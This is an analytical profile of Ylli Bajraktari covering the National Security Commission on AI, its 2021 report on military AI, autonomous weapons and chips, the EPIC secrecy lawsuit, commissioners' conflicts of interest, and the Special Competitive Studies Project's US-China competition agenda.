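# Ylli Bajraktari on AI, National Competitiveness and US-China Technology Rivalry

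## Who Ylli Bajraktari is and the two organisations he has run

Ylli Bajraktari (official papers often spell the first name Yll) is a former US defence official who has argued since 2019 that the United States must stay ahead of China in artificial intelligence. He was executive director of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an independent federal commission created by Congress, which delivered its final report in March 2021. Later that year he and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit policy organisation, which Bajraktari leads as president and chief executive. His best-known claim is that the country that wins the AI competition will set the rules for the others, and that the years up to 2030 matter most.

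### From Kosovo to the White House

Bajraktari grew up in Kosovo and traces his career to 1999, when the United States led NATO's military action against Serbian forces there. In *Ylli Bajraktari Has a New Vision for U.S. Competitiveness*, a sponsored interview that ran with *Foreign Affairs* magazine, he called this his first encounter with "U.S. power used for good" and said he joined the Defense Department to return the service. His later argument that American strength keeps democracies safe seems to reflect that experience.

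Bajraktari earned degrees from George Washington University and Harvard, worked on conflict and its aftermath at two research institutes, and joined the Pentagon's policy office in 2010, according to his official biography (SCSP's *Ylli Bajraktari*) and a fuller one from his commission years (Potomac Officers Club's *Yll Bajraktari*). He began on the Afghanistan desk, where he pressed allies for more troops, and then worked on the India desk, where part of his job was to deepen cooperation with India on military technology. He next gave policy advice as special assistant to General Martin Dempsey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, though neither biography mentions responsibility for technology in that post.

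His next job, three years in the office of Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work, had a much clearer link to great-power rivalry. There he helped plan and carry out the Third Offset Strategy. According to Work's biography, in organisational papers that NSCAI (2020) released, the strategy aimed to restore American "conventional overmatch", meaning clear superiority in non-nuclear forces, over strategic rivals. The Potomac Officers Club text calls Bajraktari "instrumental" in this. Speaker biographies are flattering, so the word may overstate his role, but the job still matters because Work later became vice chairman of NSCAI. The commission's second-ranking member and its executive director had therefore already worked together on a plan for keeping ahead of rivals.

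Bajraktari next served as chief of staff to H.R. McMaster, President Trump's national security adviser, directing work across the National Security Council so that McMaster could bring options to the president. He came to AI from defence strategy rather than computer science, and first worked on it during a later fellowship at the National Defense University, where he organised the university's first AI seminar for rising military and civilian leaders.

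When the commission hired Ylli Bajraktari, The Washington Times (2019) described it as led by Democrats and him as a former Obama-era official. That label for him is at best incomplete, since he had just run McMaster's office. The article names Ylber Bajraktari as his brother. Ylber also works at SCSP, but his writings are not evidence of Ylli's views.

### How Congress set up the commission

NSCAI came out of Section 1051 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, one of the yearly laws that set American defence policy. The act asked for a study of the "methods and means" by which the United States could develop AI and related technologies to meet its security and defence needs. Ten headings followed. They covered:

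- American competitiveness in AI
- ways to keep a technological advantage
- foreign investment and international cooperation
- research funding
- education and the workforce
- the risks of military AI, including escalation and the law of armed conflict
- ethics
- data standards and shared training data
- how to manage the technology as it evolves
- anything else relevant to the common defence

Congress included risk and ethics in the list, but it set the commission the task of working out how the United States could advance AI and hold a lead in it. The list did not include whether competing for that lead was wise, so the statute is partly responsible if the later report seems one-sided on that point.

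The secretaries of defense and commerce appointed some of the fifteen commissioners, and senior Republicans and Democrats on the congressional armed services, commerce and intelligence committees appointed the others. Mac Thornberry, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, picked Schmidt, and the committee's senior Democrat, Adam Smith, picked Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, according to FedScoop's *Alphabet, Microsoft leaders named to National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. Doubleday (2019) reports in *Former Google CEO selected to lead National Security Commission on AI* that Schmidt was chair and Work was vice chair by 18 January 2019.

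| Background | Commissioners |
|---|---|
| Large technology companies | Eric Schmidt (Alphabet, Google's parent), Safra Catz (Oracle), Andy Jassy (Amazon Web Services), Eric Horvitz (Microsoft), Andrew Moore (Google Cloud) |
| Investment | Chris Darby (In-Q-Tel, which channels new technology to the CIA), Gilman Louie (Alsop Louie Partners) |
| Research and universities | Steve Chien, Kenneth Ford, José-Marie Griffiths, William Mark, Jason Matheny |
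| Former senior officials | Robert Work, Mignon Clyburn, Katharina McFarland |

A third of the members came from companies that sell cloud computing or AI, which later drew complaints about conflicts of interest.

In *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari*, which he gave to a Senate forum on AI in 2023, Bajraktari wrote that he and Schmidt had led the commission "from 2018 to 2021". Congress passed the act in 2018, but the first firm evidence of Bajraktari in the post is an email of 9 March 2019, which he signed as executive director two days before the commissioners first met. NSCAI (2020) released the email among meeting papers, which do not give the date he was appointed.

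That first meeting, on 11 March in Arlington, Virginia, covered a threat briefing by the intelligence agencies, the National Defense Strategy, export controls and the lessons of past commissions. Schmidt and Work told their colleagues that the commission had to do more than "describe, complain, and report" and should aim at legislation and policy. The commissioners wanted to add themes including what China was doing, how AI could enhance fairness, and the challenge of making Americans "AI optimists".

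### What an executive director decides

Outsiders know how the commission worked because the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research group, sued for its records. The commission held no public meetings during its first year, as EPIC's *FOIA Cases* recounts. In December 2019 federal judge Trevor McFadden ruled that it was a federal agency and had to answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘Secret’ Artificial Intelligence Commission Subject to FOIA* (2019). The emails released after the ruling are heavily redacted and mostly cover the spring and summer of 2019, but they show the division of labour fairly well.

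Bajraktari built the commission's staff. In status memos that NSCAI (2020) released, he counted nine people in late April 2019 and sixteen by mid-May, many of them on loan from the armed forces, the State Department and other agencies. He also ran the commission's relations with the rest of Washington, meeting aides to the Senate leaders of both parties and White House officials. The commission's first report to Congress, reproduced in EPIC's *Index of Exhibits* (2020), lists the staff's duties as framing questions, convening experts, handling daily dealings with other bodies and preparing the commissioners for meetings. Framing questions gave the staff power, particularly because the commissioners had companies and universities to run and met as a full group only every other month.

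Bajraktari's influence is clearest in the change to the commission's deadline. The commission was due to finish in October 2020. On 22 April 2019 he wrote to Schmidt and Work, in an exchange that NSCAI (2020) released, for permission to ask the congressional defence committees for an extension to March 2021. His main reason was the late start, but he also wanted the months after the election for "socializing our report" with the incoming administration. Both men agreed the same morning. By the end of July the press was reporting the new date, as in C4ISRNET's *National security commission will offer big AI report in 2021* (2019). As executive director, Bajraktari could propose a change that determined which administration would receive the report, but he needed Schmidt and Work's approval before asking Congress for it.

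Drafts went through a similar channel. On 5 July 2019, according to emails that NSCAI (2021) released, Bajraktari sent Schmidt and Work a draft of the first report to Congress. He gave "all the credit" to two staff writers, asked the chairs to review the draft, and said that he would then seek approval from the full commission. Schmidt replied the next day that they should proceed. Schmidt and Work signed the version that went to Congress on 31 July. This was a short progress update, which Work told reporters had "not a lot of substance" in it, and the bargaining over the final report was surely harder. Still, the exchange shows who held the authority. Staff wrote the draft and Bajraktari managed the process, but the chairs had to agree to the text and the commissioners had to approve it.

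Quoting the final report as though he had written it would therefore be a mistake. NSCAI's *Staff List* names more than forty staff, over twenty interns and dozens of outside contributors. He signed only a single page, *Letter from the Executive Director*. In it, he wrote that nearly all the commission's partners agreed that AI is enormously powerful, that investment is urgent and that democratic principles should guide its use. He acknowledged worries that AI could create new problems and worsen old ones, and concluded that if America embraced AI on the basis of its values, it would continue to shape the world "for the good of all humankind".

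He bears more responsibility for SCSP's output, because he co-founded the organisation and runs it. But an SCSP report shows only what the organisation was willing to publish under his leadership, and its staff may have chosen every word. The best evidence of his own views is what he has said or signed alone: the letter, the Senate statement, interviews, and commentaries such as the three from 2023 that CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, lists under his name.

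### A Cold War model for a new organisation

SCSP began as a way to keep the commission's team together. Its model was the Special Studies Project, which Henry Kissinger, later secretary of state, directed in the late 1950s. Nelson Rockefeller had started the project through his family's foundation, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund. It brought together people from business, the military and universities, and published reports on foreign policy, defence, education and the economy. According to AI Today (2025), a promotional magazine for SCSP's annual expo, Kissinger suggested to Schmidt that he revive the model with AI and China as its subject, and Schmidt brought the commission's staff to SCSP. Bajraktari told the Senate that he and Schmidt had founded SCSP at Kissinger's urging to "mirror" the earlier project and carry on NSCAI's mission.

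According to the magazine, the Rockefeller project also shaped policy under four presidents. That claim is generous, since the organisation is describing its own predecessor, but it shows its ambition. Private money was also part of the model. A private non-profit can choose its own subjects and continue for as long as it has funding, whereas a federal commission has a mandate, a closing date and, since McFadden's ruling, a duty to release records.

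In his Senate statement, Bajraktari describes SCSP as nonpartisan and non-profit but does not name its donors or give its budget, so the statement does not show how far SCSP depends on Schmidt's money. This matters for judging its independence because Schmidt co-founded it and is a technology executive by background.

By 2025 SCSP had six panels, each on one aspect of American competitiveness, from foreign policy to military readiness. It also publishes reports and holds events, the largest of which is the AI+ Expo in Washington. All of this work starts from the race with China, and SCSP teaches students and officials what part they might play in it. Ryan Carpenter, who had been on the commission's research staff, runs workshops at universities. At the University of Tennessee he visited a 3D manufacturing plant and the nearby Oak Ridge National Laboratory and held a five-hour session for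 students. Carpenter told the magazine that students need to hear "that our country needs you to win this techno-economic competition". In March 2025 SCSP and the education company Coursera launched an online course for mid-level managers in national security agencies, whom SCSP thought other courses had missed.

### The race argument

Bajraktari's case for speed rests on a handful of claims that he seldom separates. Put in order, from the Senate statement and the Foreign Affairs interview, they run roughly like this:

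1. AI gives a country military, economic and political power all at once.
2. A lead in AI compounds, so that whoever is ahead in this decade will be hard to dislodge.
3. China intends to take the lead.
4. An authoritarian leader in AI would set the rules that other countries have to live with.
5. The market will not secure the American lead unaided, so government must act.

Bajraktari expresses the idea that AI confers broad power through the term "innovation power", which he credits to Schmidt. He defines it as the ability to invent, adopt and integrate new technologies. By this definition, a country could build the best AI models in the world and still fall behind if its army, factories and civil service were slow to use them.

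His argument depends far more on the claim that leads compound, and he does less to support it. He told the interviewer that "this decade will set the foundations for the rest of this century", and AI Today quotes him as saying that if America loses this competition "we will lose on everything". Neither passage explains why a country that fell a year or two behind could not catch up. If leads last, almost any delay looks reckless, but if they fade, coming second for a while is a disadvantage to weigh against others, including risks to safety.

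He can cite more evidence about China's intentions. He told senators that Beijing had "unambiguously signaled its global ambitions", and he often cites civil-military fusion, the Chinese policy of opening the work of companies and universities to the state and the armed forces. But an intention to lead doesn't show that China is close to leading. In an April 2019 interview, which Bajraktari forwarded to the commissioners under the heading *Re: AI Commission - Status Update* (2019), Work said that American planners could once count Soviet tanks and missiles, whereas a rival's AI is "essentially invisible to us" until the United States is confronted by it. That uncertainty can justify haste as insurance, but it also makes claims about who is ahead, and by how much, harder to check.

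Bajraktari is rather vague in the interview about what it would mean for China to "set the global rules." He wants the United States and its allies to offer a democratic framework for how countries develop and use technology, as an alternative to what China proposes. He assumes that the leading country's rules would spread. Rival blocs might instead each keep their own rules, in which case the United States would lose influence if it lost the lead, but China would not dominate the century.

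Bajraktari uses history to argue for a larger government role. During the Cold War, he says, most innovation happened in government laboratories, but afterwards Washington stopped investing at the same level and private companies took over. In China, he says, there is no real barrier between government and private companies. He wants a new partnership of government, industry and universities, and in 2023 he asked the Senate to act on funding, research tools, talent, organisation and governance. He told the senators that the United States led the world in AI and was home to almost all the leading generative models, but could not take that lead for granted.

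## The 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on AI

On 1 March 2021 the fifteen commissioners approved their 756-page final report and sent it to President Biden and Congress. Booz Allen, a consulting firm that works for the Pentagon, summed up the report's message with a sentence from the first page: "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era".

NSCAI's *Final Report* has two parts. Part I covers defence, including the threats that AI creates and how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should adopt it. Part II covers the competition with China in research, talent, chips, patents and alliances. The two parts depend on each other. To run AI systems, the Pentagon needed advanced chips, which the United States got almost entirely from foreign factories, and engineers, whom private companies also wanted. A thriving AI industry would do little for defence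 if the armed forces took years to buy its products. The commissioners therefore asked the government to adopt the proposals together.

The commissioners wrote that China could overtake the United States as the world leader in AI within a decade, and that American forces could lose their technical edge in the same period. They also wrote that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages", a premise that Bajraktari's race argument shares. The executive summary lists it among the things "we know" and gives no argument for it.

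Schmidt had already given another reason for urgency in an email to Bajraktari on 3 August 2019, commenting on a draft statement of the commission's beliefs. He wrote that some of the most innovative uses of AI would emerge first in China, because it had few regulations and a large, forgiving market for start-ups. EPIC (2021) obtained the email through its lawsuit.

### The main recommendations

The targets below come from the executive summary, except for the immigration figures, which VentureBeat reported on the day of the vote.

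| Area | What the commission wanted | Figure or date |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces and intelligence agencies | The groundwork for using AI widely, and readiness to fight with it | By 2025 |
| Research | Non-defence federal spending on AI research to double every year | $32 billion a year by 2026 |
| White House | A Technology Competitiveness Council led by the vice president | No date |
| Government workforce | A Digital Service Academy and a civilian reserve of technologists | No date |
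| Immigration | More employment-based green cards, and one for every new AI PhD from an accredited US university | Twice as many |
| Chips | A lead over China in the most advanced chips, with several sources of production at home | At least two generations |

Being "AI-ready" meant having shared computing infrastructure and staff who could use it, buying technology faster, and retiring weapons ill-suited to AI-enabled warfare. The commissioners called the shortage of skilled people the greatest obstacle to meeting the 2025 deadline. Their proposed academy could hardly have helped in time, since a university founded in 2022 would not have produced four-year graduates before 2026. The reserve corps and the immigration changes could have worked sooner. The commissioners also expected immigration reform to slow China's progress by drawing talented people away from the country.

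Annual doubling to reach $32 billion in 2026 implies about $2 billion in 2022 and $16 billion in 2025, so later Congresses would have had to fund most of the increase. The White House council was meant to settle decisions that fell between existing offices for security, science and the economy. Defense Daily's *AI Commission Begins Deliberating Final Report, Keeps Recommendation For White House Leadership* describes a draft in which a new assistant to the president would have run the council day to day.

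Each new generation of chip manufacturing packs more components into the same space. The commission wanted the United States to keep a two-generation lead over China, both by moving faster and by slowing China down. It asked for public money for American factories and for export controls, agreed with allies, on the machines that make advanced chips.

### Autonomous weapons and the case for a ban

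Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action. NSCAI's chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* starts from the claim that such weapons can comply with the laws of war if they are properly designed and tested and a human authorises their use. The commissioners expected some of these weapons to save civilian lives. They cited a study which found that mistaken identification was behind about half of the incidents in Afghanistan in which American forces caused civilian casualties. Better target recognition might prevent some of those mistakes.

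In the commissioners' view, a person could authorise an attack on a target or group of targets, and the weapon could then complete the remaining steps without approval for each shot. The number of further checks would depend on how uncertain the weapon's behaviour was, how grave the threat was and how much time there was to act. A weapon operating for a long period in a city might need frequent checks, in which a person reviewed its status and authorised its next actions. A similar weapon under the sea or in space would need fewer. The commissioners rejected a rule requiring approval at every step because they thought it might lead commanders to use cruder, unguided weapons.

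For testing, the commission relied on a 2012 Pentagon directive that requires senior officials to approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development and again before it enters service. It judged that existing procedures could ensure that such weapons were safe and lawful. This is hard to reconcile with a later chapter, where it found traditional testing insufficient for AI and called for "an entirely new type". Its confidence in the Pentagon seems to have rested more on the department's record and rules than on any proven method of testing AI.

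They gave several reasons for opposing a global ban:

- States had discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition.
- Nobody could verify compliance.
- Russian and Chinese promises "likely would be empty ones", so a treaty would mainly restrain countries that keep their word.
- If allies joined and the United States did not, their forces would find it harder to fight together.

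Human Rights Watch had already taken the opposite position, calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before armies came to depend on them. It argued that the weapons would have difficulty complying with humanitarian law and would leave a gap in accountability, and that letting machines make life-and-death decisions is morally outrageous. The Stop Killer Robots campaign, a coalition that Human Rights Watch helped found, seeks a treaty on the same grounds.

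The points about accountability and morality are the hardest to answer, because they would hold even if machines aimed better than soldiers. The commissioners replied that a commander is clearly responsible when a weapon does what the commander intended. For the harder case, when a weapon does something nobody intended, they said only that states must test their weapons and make sure that individuals remain accountable. An article in Just Security, a national security law forum, criticized this answer, arguing that unpredictable weapons undermine the human decisions that the law requires. It also noted that the commissioners themselves wanted tighter control in cities, and asked what limits should apply beyond nuclear weapons.

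The commission's best argument was that autonomy in weapons is hard to verify. Autonomy lies largely in software, so a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical from outside. To tell them apart, inspectors would need access at short notice to the code inside a rival's weapons, which no major power is likely to grant. The commission still asked the defence and energy departments to develop ways for weapons to keep tamper-proof records that inspectors could spot-check, and it was open to limits on particular technologies once such checks worked.

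### Nuclear decisions and the talks with China

The commissioners wanted the US government to declare publicly that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same pledge from Russia and China. They thought AI could help with early warning, but that people had to make the decision to launch. They feared that automated systems would speed up a crisis or misread a signal, leaving leaders no time to step back.

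The commissioners admitted that nobody could verify this pledge either, although they had rejected a weapons treaty partly for that reason. They explained the difference with a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each country might build a risky automated launch system out of fear that its rivals were doing so, and reassurance would weaken that motive. This argument is plausible for nuclear launch, where automation endangers the country that adopts it, but less so for ordinary weapons, where a state that secretly broke a ban might win battles. Still, supporters of a treaty can fairly point out that the commissioners accepted that an unverifiable promise can be worth having.

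The commission also proposed regular talks with China on military AI. The talks might lead to an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, and to "automated escalation tripwires" that would prevent a conflict from escalating unless a human decided to escalate it.

Both governments have since moved in this direction. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which the commission had named as the place for such a statement, promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Such an agreement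 would cover much more than nuclear weapons, but Voice of America did not find it in the written statements. China's account, which Catherine Thorbecke quoted in December 2026, was that AI should stay "always under human control". None of these statements defines human control or provides a way to verify it.

### Justified confidence

The commission's general standard for trusting AI was "justified confidence", a term it took from an international engineering standard. NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* explains that people need good grounds for relying on a system, and stronger grounds the more they depend on it. Officials therefore have to ask how much confidence is enough for each task.

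The report called for more research on making AI reliable and on how people work with it, since users can trust a machine too much or too little. It asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology to supply metrics and testing tools. It also recommended that every national security agency and branch of the armed forces appoint a full-time senior official for responsible AI. At the time, only the Defense Department had a dedicated one. Agencies were also to monitor and audit systems in use, review the riskiest ones and let staff report irresponsible practice.

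The commissioners also gave practical reasons for making AI safe. They wrote that if AI systems fail unpredictably, leaders will not adopt them and Congress will not fund them. They presented safety largely as a condition of adopting AI quickly, and they did not ask Congress to forbid particular uses.

Civil liberties groups objected to that omission. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union told VentureBeat that the government should establish civil rights protections before intelligence agencies and the military deploy AI widely. In *Playing Both Sides* (2022), Ben Winters, a lawyer at EPIC, accused the commission of paying "lip service" to democratic values without specific proposals to protect individuals. That is too harsh, since EPIC itself credits the commissioners with recommending mandatory risk assessments, an independent auditor and a task force on legal restrictions.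 EPIC's complaint that they proposed no binding limits is better founded.

In his letter, Bajraktari said the commission had taken concerns about AI seriously, but he named no safeguard and put no recommendation above the others. In Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*, he said that after publication the commissioners would concentrate on getting specific proposals into the next defence authorisation act.

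### From recommendation to law

Well before its 2021 final report, the commission was issuing recommendations every quarter because, as NSCAI explained in the first set, holding ideas back for a year would not serve the national interest. It also drafted legislative text and executive orders for others to adopt. In 2020 NSCAI told a congressional hearing that both the House and Senate versions of the 2021 defence bill contained its proposals. The final act allowed the defence secretary to set up a steering committee on emerging technology, which the commission had recommended earlier that year. The proposal was specific and the law followed within months, so this is fairly strong evidence of influence.

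Chip policy was a bigger success, but it is harder to attribute to the commission. The commissioners asked for factory subsidies and a large tax credit. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in grants and $13 billion for research, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the chipmakers' trade body. It also created a 25% tax credit for chip factories. ITIF (2024), a technology policy think tank, wanted the credit extended to companies that design chips. Congress raised the credit to 35% in 2025.

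But the industry association traces the CHIPS Act's origins to the first Trump administration, which left office six weeks before the commission reported. By the time of the report, there was already a global chip shortage, and Biden had promised money to address it. The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* argues that Schmidt and his proxies played a major role in shaping the law. Even if they did, much of that influence may have come from his wider network rather than the report. The commission probably strengthened a campaign that was already under way.

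It is uncertain whether the policy secured the intended lead. Oxman (2026), speaking for a technology trade association, told a House committee in April 2026 that the United States was still ahead of China. He also cited Huawei's 2023 advanced chip as a sign that the gap was shrinking, and pointed to Chinese plans to invest $142 billion in the industry. ITIF (2025) counted $450 billion in private investment announced in the United States since 2022, including 17 new factories. If companies carry out all those plans, the United States could make nearly 30% of the most advanced chips by 2032.

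The research target fared worse. For 2022, the Biden administration requested $1.7 billion for civilian AI research, according to Winters, which was close to the commission's first yearly target. But funding did not double each year as the commission had proposed, and in May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators was still urging Congress to reach the commission's $32 billion goal "as soon as possible". The Biden administration also did not create the Technology Competitiveness Council or the Digital Service Academy.

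The call for better testing had a different kind of traceable effect. *Test and Evaluation Challenges* (2023), a National Academies study for the Air Force, quotes the commission's finding that AI needs a new type of testing. But the commission's own claim in September 2021 that its work had "inspired hundreds of bills" is weak evidence of its influence, because members of both parties were already writing bills on AI and China.

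### The lawsuit over secrecy

EPIC's lawsuit, filed in September 2019, was about closed meetings as well as records. In its first year the commission held five full meetings, dozens of working-group meetings and more than a hundred briefings in private. EPIC argued that this broke the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires advisory bodies to announce their meetings, hold them in public and publish their papers.

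After losing on the Freedom of Information Act, the government argued that a body covered by that act could not also be covered by the advisory committee law. It added that the commissioners were permanent part-time federal employees, whom that law exempts. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Judge McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected both arguments. He found that the commissioners were temporary employees who worked intermittently, and that Congress had placed the commission under both laws. He dismissed EPIC's separate claims under administrative law for lack of jurisdiction, but held that the commission had to open its meetings and records.

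The ruling came nine months before the final report, so the public could watch the later meetings, including the vote to approve the report, but not the early sessions at which the commissioners set their agenda. EPIC (2021) announced a settlement in July 2021, and the commission closed that October.

### The commissioners' commercial interests

In an interview with Tech Policy Press, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman disputed the commission's independence because so many members were senior figures at large technology companies. Their companies stood to gain from some of the proposals. The chapter on the foundations of future defence called for new digital infrastructure at the Pentagon, and the chapter on innovation called for a national research system built partly on cloud computing, which Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle all sell.

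VentureBeat reported that Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google abstained on those two chapters because of perceived conflicts of interest. It mentioned no abstention by Andy Jassy of Amazon or Safra Catz of Oracle, whose companies had a similar interest. Congress wanted people who understood AI, and many of them worked in industry. That justifies having them on the commission, but it does not justify letting them vote on proposals that could bring their companies business.

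Schmidt's interests were broader. Winters lists an early investment in Rebellion Defense, which develops AI for the military, and stakes in several other AI companies. Schmidt filed a 38-page financial disclosure with the commission, which withheld all of it from EPIC. Later, in a form for a House hearing, Schmidt (2023) declared "numerous investments" and named Rebellion Defense among the companies he served as a director, officer or adviser.

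Schmidt was also criticised for his Chinese investments. The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* (2024) reported that in 2019 a Schmidt foundation put nearly $17 million into a fund linked to Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese investor in AI companies. SCSP is a programme of the same foundation. The investment looks hypocritical, but it is poor evidence that money shaped the commission's report, because a harder American line on China could have hurt those holdings. Schmidt's stakes in American AI companies are the more serious conflict of interest, since he was recommending that the government spend more on AI.

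The same investigation reported that in September 2019 an employee of Schmidt's private venture fund emailed the commission's staff, copying Bajraktari, to ask for suggestions of people Schmidt could meet "in a personal capacity" in China. A research director replied that they would be "happy to help out". Federal rules bar such officials from using staff time for private purposes, though the emails do not show what suggestions the staff made. SCSP declined to comment. Being copied on the request is weak evidence against Bajraktari, but the exchange shows how easily Schmidt's private office could call on the commission's staff.

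## SCSP's programme for out-competing China by 2030

SCSP builds its programme on Schmidt's idea of innovation power. In June 2024, Bajraktari told the Council on Foreign Relations that military, economic and soft power are no longer enough for a country to lead (*A Strategy for U.S. Competitiveness in Innovation*, CFR transcript). Schmidt had developed the idea in a 2023 Foreign Affairs essay, where he argued that digital technology speeds up its own improvement. Faster computers help engineers build even faster ones, which was not true of aircraft.

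Adoption and money are also part of this feedback loop. A country that uses a new machine widely collects data from it, learns to make it cheaply and earns revenue, all of which go into the next version. If the loop is strong, whoever gets ahead should pull further ahead over time, as the race argument assumes, and countries that adopt a technology fastest should end up inventing more of it. These predictions can be tested, at least roughly. A lead that shrinks while the leader is still investing heavily would count against the loop, as would a country that keeps inventing the best version of something it hardly uses.

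In a letter at the front of *Offset-X Evolved* (Lyons, Ryseff and colleagues, 2025), Bajraktari and Schmidt wrote that many innovations "no longer bestow lengthy or enduring advantages" and need constant updating. This fits badly with the idea of a lasting lead. Short leads are still a reason for armed forces to move fast, but they also mean that a country that falls behind can expect to catch up.

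### Why 2025 to 2030

SCSP published its first major report, *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness*, in September 2022. Staff wrote most of it, but Schmidt and Bajraktari signed the preface, in which they call competition with China "the defining feature of world politics today".

The report gives several reasons for treating 2025 to 2030 as the decisive period. China's military and economic plans had to succeed in this decade, because an ageing population and slower growth would weaken it afterwards unless technology offset them. Its leaders might therefore take more risks before 2030, including over Taiwan. In the same years, companies and governments would settle on the main platforms for AI, biotechnology, quantum computing and new forms of energy. The European Union and China were already writing rules for digital technology. A new presidential term would also begin in 2025,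 and SCSP wanted proposals ready for it.

These reasons support different conclusions. If China is running out of time, the United States should be in a stronger position after 2030, provided it avoids disaster before then. That is a good argument for deterring an attack on Taiwan this decade, but it hardly supports Bajraktari's claim that this decade lays the foundations for the rest of the century. Only the point about platforms supports that claim, and it depends on the feedback loop.

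In SCSP's description of defeat, China captures most of the value of the next wave of technology, and its companies replace American ones in cloud services, social media and search. Countries that rely on Chinese networks, including American allies, come under Beijing's political influence, and other countries copy China's surveillance and censorship. China annexes Taiwan, then cuts the United States off from rare earths and advanced chips, which cripples the American armed forces and causes a depression.

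SCSP calls a losing scenario "plausible" but puts no probability on it. The worst part of that scenario also depends on China taking Taiwan, which made 92% of the most advanced chips, and a lead in AI would not by itself give China control of the island. Without Taiwan, Chinese control of the chip supply looks unlikely. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, considers Chinese dominance of chips highly unlikely. Its *China’s High-Tech Drive in 10 Charts* notes that firms from the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and Britain still dominate chip design, advanced manufacturing and the machines that make chips.

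### The 2022 proposals

SCSP blamed American weakness on a change in how innovation works. After the Second World War, government, universities and industry together produced the technology behind the moon landings and the internet. Venture capital later gained influence as the government lost it, but investors mostly avoided projects that needed many years and a lot of equipment. Manufacturers moved production to East Asia, which made sense for each company but left the United States dependent on factories near its main rival.

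SCSP's remedy was a national process for choosing and funding technologies. Officials would ask whether a technology could change the economy or the military balance, whether rivals were positioned to lead in it, and whether American companies would secure an advantage without help. They would also ask whether it had "first-mover" features such as network effects. SCSP was more careful here than Bajraktari usually is in public, because it wanted officials to establish case by case whether a lead would last.

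It expected AI, computing and communications networks to remain contested until 2030, and added biotechnology, energy and manufacturing as contests the United States had to win. The proposals covered much more than research:

- **Industry:** money for digital infrastructure, skills and factories for critical parts, with tighter limits on investment and exports that help China.
- **Defence:** a new military strategy called Offset-X.
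- **Alliances:** affordable alternatives to Chinese networks for countries that do not want to choose sides, and joint research with allies, which would nearly double the scale of American research spending.
- **Intelligence:** a centre to track rivals' economies and technologies, and a stronger organisation for collecting publicly available information.
- **Society:** protection for privacy and limits on some uses of facial recognition, partly because public distrust could slow adoption.

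Four days after the report came out, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave a keynote at SCSP's technology summit (Boston Global Forum, 2022). He said the United States could no longer aim to stay only a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips and had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". That went beyond NSCAI's target of at least two generations. Three weeks later the Commerce Department imposed broad export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China. Officials must have been drafting such complicated rules well before the summit, so these events are better evidence that SCSP had access to senior officials than that it influenced their policy.

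### Talent, chips, energy and adoption

By the following summer, ChatGPT had made AI the main topic. At the Aspen Security Forum in July 2023, Bajraktari said that technology was the dominant feature of the competition and that AI was "that technology". According to the transcript, Aspen Security Forum's *U.S. Competitiveness*, he wanted the country to do four things within 18 months: reorganise its government around technology, train more scientists and engineers while reforming immigration, carry out the CHIPS Act, and strengthen the partnership between universities, government and industry. He did not list energy. SCSP's report on generative AI, published later that year, was subtitled "The Future of Innovation Power".

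In 2024 SCSP published *Vision for Competitiveness*, which it modelled on NSC-68, a secret 1950 American strategy paper that argued for a large military build-up against the Soviet Union. Bajraktari told the CFR audience that SCSP's vision had three pillars. The first was a closer partnership between government, companies and universities, which lacked the computing power they needed for AI. The second was to use new technology in diplomacy, defence and intelligence against an "axis of disruptors", meaning China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The third was to prepare the economy, schools and workers for AI. The six priority technologies were essentially the same as in 2022.

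Bajraktari's fears had become more specific. He said he would worry more about China getting ahead in artificial general intelligence (AGI) than about a Chinese breakthrough in fusion or the loss of Taiwan. AGI means AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. He discussed energy mainly because others raised it, and said that AI's demand for electricity would push the country towards several sources at once, including fusion, fission and solar power. When the moderator, Nicholas Thompson, asked whether the United States should keep a fusion breakthrough from China even if sharing it would help the climate, Bajraktari said it would depend on the user and the wider political situation.

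On adoption, Bajraktari singled out the Pentagon, which he said was "not notorious for using the latest and greatest software" and needed to buy and integrate software much faster.

Thompson also asked why the country needed another NSC-68 when it led in AI models, chips and research. Bajraktari answered that China had overtaken the United States in solar power, 5G and digital infrastructure while Washington was not paying attention. His best example is 5G, because Huawei's equipment spread through much of the world before the United States had an alternative to sell. But SCSP itself credits American diplomacy and export controls with slowing China's advance in 5G, which shows that a government can act late and still recover some ground.

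### The council that SCSP could not get

Bajraktari's first request at Aspen was for a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, which NSCAI had proposed in 2021. He compared it with the National Security Council, created after the Second World War, and the economic council created after the Cold War. Zoë Baird, a senior Commerce Department official on the same panel, was less interested in structure. According to the Aspen Security Forum, her priorities were carrying out the CHIPS Act very fast, addressing the challenges of AI and increasing investment in green energy.

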